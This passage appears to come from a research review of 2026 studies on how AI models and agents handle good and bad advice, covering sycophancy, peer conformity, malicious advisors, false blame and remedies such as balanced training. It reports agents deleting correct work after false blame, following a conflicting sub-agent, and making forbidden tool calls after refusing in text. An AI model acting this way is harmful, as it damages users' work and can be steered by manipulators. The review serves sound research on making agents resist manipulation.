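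Wu and colleagues also tried warning the Gemini models that users may suggest steps based on false beliefs. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop on Terminal-Bench shrank from 46.7% to 18.3%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's drop of 20.0% disappeared. On SWE-bench Verified, the warning did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro. A separate instruction helped against insistent customers, but it gave away part of the answer by warning of "invalid cancellations" and "unnecessary human transfers", which were among the planted suggestions. Wu and colleagues did not test either instruction with good suggestions, so their results can't show whether the agents got better at recognizing bad suggestions or just became less willing to follow any.

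### Benevolent and malicious advisors

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) compared good and bad advice on the same tasks. Six models, including Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, looked for a safe download among risky websites, picked the best of four second-hand listings, chose which of four proposed code changes to merge, and solved Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The advisor, GPT-5, was given the best choice and argued for or against it at each step. The agents were told only that the suggestions came from an external advisor.

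Robinson and colleagues define vigilance as the ability to use good advice and reject bad advice. They measure it by comparing how often agents succeed with good advice, with bad advice and with no advice.

| Task | No advice | Malicious advisor | Benevolent advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Shopping | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
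| Sokoban | 66.7% | 46.7% | 85.0% |

These tests are small, with four web tasks and ten of every other kind. The agents also had little opportunity to check the advice. They could not run the code they were choosing between, so code merging and shopping resembled multiple-choice questions with advice backed by arguments.

Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). On the three tasks other than Sokoban, malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and benevolent ones +0.54. The researchers conclude that the models can evaluate advice but trust the advisor naively. Asking for a rating may prompt scrutiny that the models would otherwise skip, but they would still have been able to judge the advice. This explanation would also fit the unexamined agreement that Wu and colleagues found.

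On the same three tasks, telling the agents that the advice could be "helpful or manipulative" raised their success rate with a malicious advisor from 30.6% to 48.7%, but lowered it with a benevolent one from 91.1% to 75.5%. At these rates, the warning improves the average success rate only if the advisor is malicious more than about 46% of the time.

Robinson and colleagues also built a "vigilance harness", a program that has the model choose an action without seeing the advice, rates the advised action separately, and then weighs the two. Agents using it succeeded 66.9% of the time with a malicious advisor and 73.9% with a benevolent one, compared with 71.2% with no advice. Good advice therefore raised the success rate by fewer than 3 percentage points with the harness, down from about 20 without it, although the researchers say the harness largely keeps the benefit of good advice.

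Skill at a task did not clearly predict vigilance. Across 18 pairings of a model with a task, the correlation between success without advice and success with a malicious advisor was 0.28, which could be due to chance. Robinson and colleagues treat the two abilities as largely separate, but with so few pairings the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.2 to 0.7. The models' average success without advice also varied little, from 67% to 74%. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) likewise found only a weak link in question answering. Some of the best performers became highly vulnerable when a wrong suggestion came with a justification written by another model.

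### Acting against the evidence

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models respond to false claims they cannot check, using 365 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In each scored run, the agent had finished or inherited correct work, with saved evidence that supported it, and was then falsely told that this work had caused a fault. It could not get the facts needed to settle the matter, so it should have left the work alone and asked for evidence.

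Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7, an open Chinese model, in 60.1%. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that a website needed a certificate setting for its secure connections, then deleted the setting.

An agent's admissions were an imperfect guide to its actions. The Chinese models Kimi-K3 and Hy3 accepted the blame to almost the same degree, but Kimi-K3 damaged the work in 23.4% of runs and Hy3 in 30.7%.

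Mao and colleagues conclude that stronger models often damage work after finding the evidence that supports it. This happened in 59% of Sonnet 5's damaging runs, but mainly because Sonnet 5 used the evidence fully in 93% of all its runs. When both models had used the evidence fully, Sonnet 5 was less likely to damage the work than the weaker MiniMax-M2.7 (8% of such runs, compared with 19%).

### Displayed model names

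In most experiments on advice, the researchers choose a model's advisors, but an agent that delegates work often chooses its own. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave a coordinating agent four sub-agents, one of which had an aim that conflicted with the user's. They then changed the names and descriptions that the coordinator saw.

After receiving evidence against the bad sub-agent's recommendation, the coordinator still adopted it in 58.0% of cases when the true model names were displayed and in 69.9% when the names were exchanged. Reversing the labels showing whether a sub-agent belonged to the coordinator's own model family affected which sub-agents the coordinator consulted more than whose advice it followed. The share of tasks in which it obtained the bad advice rose from 25.9% to 74.6%, while the share in which that advice determined what it did rose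 from 18.1% to 25.3%.

The labels may not explain the whole difference. In the paper's paired examples, the models behind the sub-agents changed along with the label, so some coordinators may have been responding to differences in the quality of the sub-agents' work.

### How well question answering predicts behaviour

XYEval allows a rough comparison between answering questions and working as an agent, because it tested the same five models on Humanity's Last Exam and on five agent benchmarks. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 lost the least on the exam and also had the smallest average losses as agents (14% and 12%). The order of the other three models changed. GPT-5.5 lost the most on the exam but ranked in the middle as an agent (21%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the middle on the exam and had the largest average loss as an agent (28%). Every model lost a larger share of its score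 as an agent than on the exam. However, the exam hints never stated a wrong answer, so they were weaker than the bare advice in most multiple-choice studies.

Results on one agent benchmark may also be a poor predictor of results on another. Of the five models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the smallest drop on SWE-benchVerified but the second-largest on Terminal-Bench. Rankings of so few models are rough, but they suggest that the task matters at least as much as whether the model has tools.

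*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested models over rounds of conversation, which is closer to agent work than answering questions, but gave them no tools. Six older models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and a user then contradicted them. The models gave up a right answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. Accuracy should therefore have fallen by 13.3 percentage points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3, so the size of the effect is unclear.

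In *Mind the GAP* (2026), six models refused harmful requests in text but still attempted forbidden tool calls, sometimes even when their instructions stressed safety. The paper did not study advice, but a model might likewise reject a wrong claim in conversation and still act on it.

An agent's susceptibility also depends on the software that runs it. When Mao and colleagues moved Grok 4.5 from Claude Code to OpenCode, another coding tool, the share of runs in which it damaged correct work after false blame rose from 27.3% to 43.1%. The same move lowered MiniMax-M3's rate from 41.7% to 32.7%. A multiple-choice test can't detect such differences. None of these studies gave each model the same problem and the same wrong suggestion both as a multiple-choice question and as a task with tools, which would test more directly whether results on the first predict behavior on the second.

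## Resisting wrong advice without refusing right advice

A decision-maker who never changes an answer can't be misled, but can't be corrected either. A test that uses only wrong advice would give such a decision-maker a perfect score. Wu and colleagues' test of a warning had this limitation.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured how 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters responded to both wrong and right advice. Each model first answered alone. On questions it got right, four scripted peers then agreed on a wrong answer, and "resistance" is the share of right answers the model kept. On questions it got wrong, the peers agreed on the right answer, and "receptivity" is the share of wrong answers the model corrected. Receptivity is the beneficial revision rate, and resistance is 100% minus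 the harmful revision rate.

The four wrong peers persuaded the models on 22.8% of the questions they had answered correctly in MMLU, a broad-knowledge exam. The rate was 54.8% on GPQA, which has hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for facts without offering answer options. Larger models were no harder to persuade, but models yielded much less in subjects they knew well. Lucky guesses inflate the multiple-choice figures. The four peers still overturned 14.7% of MMLU answers when Hussain and Nielbo counted only those that a model had also kept against a single wrong peer.

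### Six remedies on two scales

Hussain and Nielbo then tested six remedies, four of them from earlier studies.

| Remedy | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| One peer dissents with another wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% | 40.3% | 66.3% |
| "Focus only on the question itself" | 80.0% | 53.8% | 44.9% | 64.6% |
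| Model told it is a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Model told to switch only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% | 45.7% | 58.8% |
| Model told to reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% | 49.4% | 54.0% |
| Model works through the question step by step first | 77.5% | 61.8% | 45.8% | 60.0% |

In every row but the last, the model had to answer at once. The researchers plotted those six rows as points, with receptivity on one axis and resistance on the other, and fitted a straight line through them. On MMLU the line is roughly

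resistance = 104 − 0.48 × receptivity

with both in per cent, so each extra point of resistance cost about two points of receptivity. Six points are few for a general law, but the line slopes downwards within almost every model as well as on average.

These prompts seem to have changed how readily a model switches without improving its ability to tell when it should. Similarly, making a smoke alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but makes it miss more fires, and only a better sensor reduces both.

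### When a stubborn model is more accurate

Telling models to reconsider the question raised their resistance to wrong advice on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered their receptivity to right advice by 15.3. The instruction therefore improves accuracy only if peers dispute a model's right answers more than about 1.9 times (15.3 ÷ 7.9) as often as they rightly dispute its wrong ones.

How often each kind of dispute arises depends on how accurate the model and its peers are. Suppose the model is right with probability *a*, and its peers always agree and are right with probability *q*, independently of the model. If it keeps right answers that its peers share, and never finds the right answer when everyone is wrong, then

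final accuracy = *aq* + *a*(1 − *q*) × resistance + (1 − *a*)*q* × receptivity

Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly alone, which is about average for MMLU. If its peers are right half the time, its final accuracy is 73.0% without the instruction and 74.1% with it, though ignoring its peers would keep it at 75%. If they are right 80% of the time, its final accuracy is 83.2% without the instruction and 81.3% with it. The instruction makes no difference to accuracy when the peers are right about 61% of the time.

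On GPQA, where the models averaged 36.9% alone, the break-even point is 23%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. So a model that knows little about a subject should nearly always stay open to advice. Real peers tend to miss the same questions as the model, which changes these break-even points, but the ratio of about two to one still applies.

### Training against sycophancy

Training can create the same problem. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one reply in each pair it is shown. They also measured how often the models corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note that supported the right one.

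On a fact-checking dataset, the training made Llama 3.1 8B 32.9 points less likely to give up a right answer, but 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong one after reading the note. On questions about obscure people and works, the same kind of training improved both behaviours, reducing yielding by 41.9 points and increasing correction by 9.6. Training on both pressure and evidence improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 model-dataset pairs. Qwen3-8B seldom yielded before training, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more often on all four datasets.

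The notes in this experiment were always true, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment can't distinguish a closed-minded model from one that has become properly wary of notes. Models that follow any note would score well on their measure, including those that believed Kumar and Chopra's invented source.

The two behaviours also seem to share internal mechanisms. Of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each, 32 to 45 were the same, depending on the model. Shapira and colleagues similarly found that components behind deference to users also help models update on other information in a prompt. They argue that models are sycophantic on factual questions because this useful process gives a user's claim too much weight. Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two behaviours by adjusting the models' internal activity, but only 10 of the 36 settings they tested improved correction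 without increasing yielding.

### Some models discriminate better than others

The trade-off between resisting wrong advice and accepting right advice limits changes to a single model more than it limits comparisons between models. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared ten models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 600 four-option questions. After a right answer, a user suggested a wrong option, and after a wrong answer, the user suggested the right one. "Selectivity" is the rate of beneficial revisions minus the rate of harmful ones.

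| Model | Harmful revision | Beneficial revision | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.9% | 43.4% | 33.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

GPT-4o did better than Llama 4 Maverick on both measures, so better discrimination is possible. SmolLM3-3B, an open model, adopted whatever the user suggested.

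Selectivity, like the net gain that Kim and Khashabi calculated, does not account for how often the first answer is right, so it is a poor guide to accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku's selectivity is nearly twice that of GPT-4o mini. But if a user disputed every answer in this way, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy would fall from 72.9% to about 65%, while GPT-4o mini's would rise from 79.1% to about 83%.

### Training for selective trust

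*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reported that models trained only to resist wrong answers lost much of their ability to accept right ones, and that training only for acceptance had the opposite effect. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. When Llama 3.1 70B discussed questions with the smaller 8B model, the team's accuracy depended on which model spoke first, but after balanced training the team did well in either order.

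Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) refined this idea in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. They presented each question in four versions: with no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint or irrelevant text. For training, they chose questions that a model answered correctly without a hint but incorrectly with a misleading one. They then trained the model to prefer the correct reply to the incorrect one, using all four versions equally often. The table gives results on separate test questions.

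| Model | Harmful revision | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, right hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 35.0% | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| With a warning in the prompt | 18.3% | 92.8% | 96.5% |
| Trained on misleading hints only | 19.1% | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| Trained on all four versions | 16.3% | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 31.5% | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| With a warning in the prompt | 21.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
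| Trained on misleading hints only | 23.3% | 70.9% | 56.4% |
| Trained on all four versions | 20.6% | 72.0% | 80.0% |

This is good evidence that training can make models harder to mislead without making them refuse right advice. The contrast with one-sided training is clearest for Llama, which, after training on misleading hints alone, did much worse with a right hint than with no hint.

The balanced training did not make the models better at using right hints, however. A right hint raised Llama's accuracy by 9.0 points before training and 8.0 after, and Qwen's by 3.6 and 3.1. The models could already answer the training questions, so they got no practice in using advice to correct a mistake, which may explain the lack of improvement. A simple warning achieved most of the training's reduction in harmful revision, but it lowered accuracy by one or two points when the hint was right.

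### Checking the advice

To get better at both resisting wrong advice and accepting right advice, a decision-maker needs information that helps it tell them apart. One source is its own work on the question. In the study by Hussain and Nielbo, reasoning step by step was the only remedy that raised both resistance and receptivity on MMLU. In the 20 subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that depend on recall, neither changed significantly. The researchers divided the subjects this way after seeing the results, but a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

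Part of the gain may come from reasoning rather than advice. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, and the study did not test reasoning without peers. If a model found its own mistake by reasoning, the study would count the correction as receptivity. The improvement in accuracy is useful either way, but it doesn't show that models became better judges of their peers.

Reasoning was less dependable in other studies. Qu and colleagues found that it reduced harmful revision only when all the peers were wrong, and that asking models to reflect after seeing the peers' answers made them less likely to change any answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes cited the right evidence in their reasoning but still adopted a peer's wrong conclusion.

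Hussain and Nielbo predict that searching for a fact or using another tool would help even when a model can't work out the answer, but they did not test this. Having tools is not enough, since the agents in XYEval had them and still followed bad suggestions. None of the studies described here ran a direct test, which would give agents the same good and bad advice with and without a way to check it.

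Checks also take time and money. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests models on 324 scenarios in which they decide whether to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. Every scenario states the costs and probabilities, so the best choice can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice 99.0% of the time. But in 32 scenarios where a check cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 still checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Many of these checks would have been worthless even if they were free, because no result could have changed the best decision.

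In the "vigilance harness" built by Robinson and colleagues, the agent checks each suggestion by rating it. The harness also keeps a trust score for the advisor, and follows a suggestion that conflicts with the agent's own choice only if trust exceeds the agent's estimated ability. If trust starts at 0.5 and the agent gives the first suggestion a positive rating *v*, the harness's formulas imply that

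new trust = 0.5 + *v*² ÷ 4

An agent that succeeds alone 70% of the time would therefore need to rate a first suggestion at about 0.9 to follow it. Good suggestions were rated only 0.54 on average, which is probably why the harness used them so little.

By the study's success rates, the harness is the best policy only when about 32% to 39% of advisors are malicious. With fewer malicious advisors, agents would do better to follow advice without the harness, and with more, they would do better to take no advice. The range might be wider in other settings.

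### Requiring reasons

Reasons help only if the decision-maker can tell good ones from bad. When Hussain and Nielbo had wrong peers add the empty reason that their answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", the models yielded slightly more often on MMLU, up from 22.8% to 24.9%. The rate fell to 18.6% when the peers instead said they were absolutely certain. The instruction to switch only for a specific reason did not fairly test requiring reasons, because the peers in that condition gave none. A model that obeyed it strictly would have refused every correction for which it couldn't find a reason on its own.

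Ni's results for Qwen3.5-27B are more encouraging. When nothing came before the advice, adding an explanation to it raised harmful revision nearly as much as beneficial revision. When Qwen's own worked answer came first, the explanation raised harmful revision less than half as much as beneficial revision. Explanations may therefore work best when a model has its own reasoning to compare them with, though this evidence comes from one model.

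### Tracking an advisor's record

A source label can lead a model to reject right advice as well as accept wrong advice. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, models corrected 7 to 15 points fewer wrong answers when the same true note appeared as the user's own claim. A source's record of past accuracy is a better guide than its label, if the model uses it. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) found that stating a higher level of trust in peers made models accept more corrections but also more wrong answers. Changing a trust score that doesn't track accuracy therefore only trades one kind of error for the other.

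Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, showed models how each peer had answered five earlier questions. Small models trained in the usual way, with rewards for right answers, largely ignored this history. When the reliable and unreliable peers swapped roles, accuracy changed by at most about five points for models that could read the peers' reasoning.

The researchers then split the task into two steps. The model first read only the history and wrote an assessment of each peer, then saw the new question with that assessment. In one test, a single peer was always right and three others argued for wrong answers containing subtle mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.9% with this method. It scored 87.8% both with the peers but no history and when working alone. The test had only 90 questions, and a model could do very well by identifying the one peer that was never wrong.

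An advisor could also misuse a good record by giving right answers until it is trusted and then giving a wrong one. When a previously reliable peer gave a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%.

Agents that remember which peers were useful don't always give better final answers. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each, and only two of the passages held the evidence needed to answer a question. Agents that kept a record from earlier questions consulted other agents holding the evidence four to five percentage points more often, but their answers were not detectably more accurate. Keeping the record also required feedback on how good each answer was. *Σ-Mem* (2026), another system for tracking peers, likewise needs outside feedback, which many real tasks don't provide.

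### Collecting answers before sharing them

If every advisor answers before reading the others' answers, as in the first round of a Delphi survey, speaking order can't shape those answers. Anonymisation can then hide who gave each answer, but neither step makes the advisors' errors independent. Nee and colleagues measured the remaining dependence among seven models that had answered separately. The average correlation between their errors was 0.285, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent models:

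7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.285) = 2.58

At least one of the seven models gave the right answer on 99.8% of questions, so the difficulty was knowing which model to believe. The most common answer was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the best single model.

Weighting each model's answer by its record on other questions raised accuracy to 96.2%. The weight is the logarithm of the odds that the model is right, so one model that is right 95% of the time outweighs five that are right 63% of the time. Nee and colleagues stress that this method closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the 99.8% ceiling. However, the best model alone would have closed 60% of the gap, so the other six added less than one percentage point of accuracy.

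Nee and colleagues recommend collecting answers independently and then judging between them, but they never let the models read one another's answers, so their figures can't show how much accuracy independence preserves. Testing that would require the same models to answer the same questions both privately and in sequence, with each model reading the earlier answers, and to have the final answer chosen the same way in both cases.
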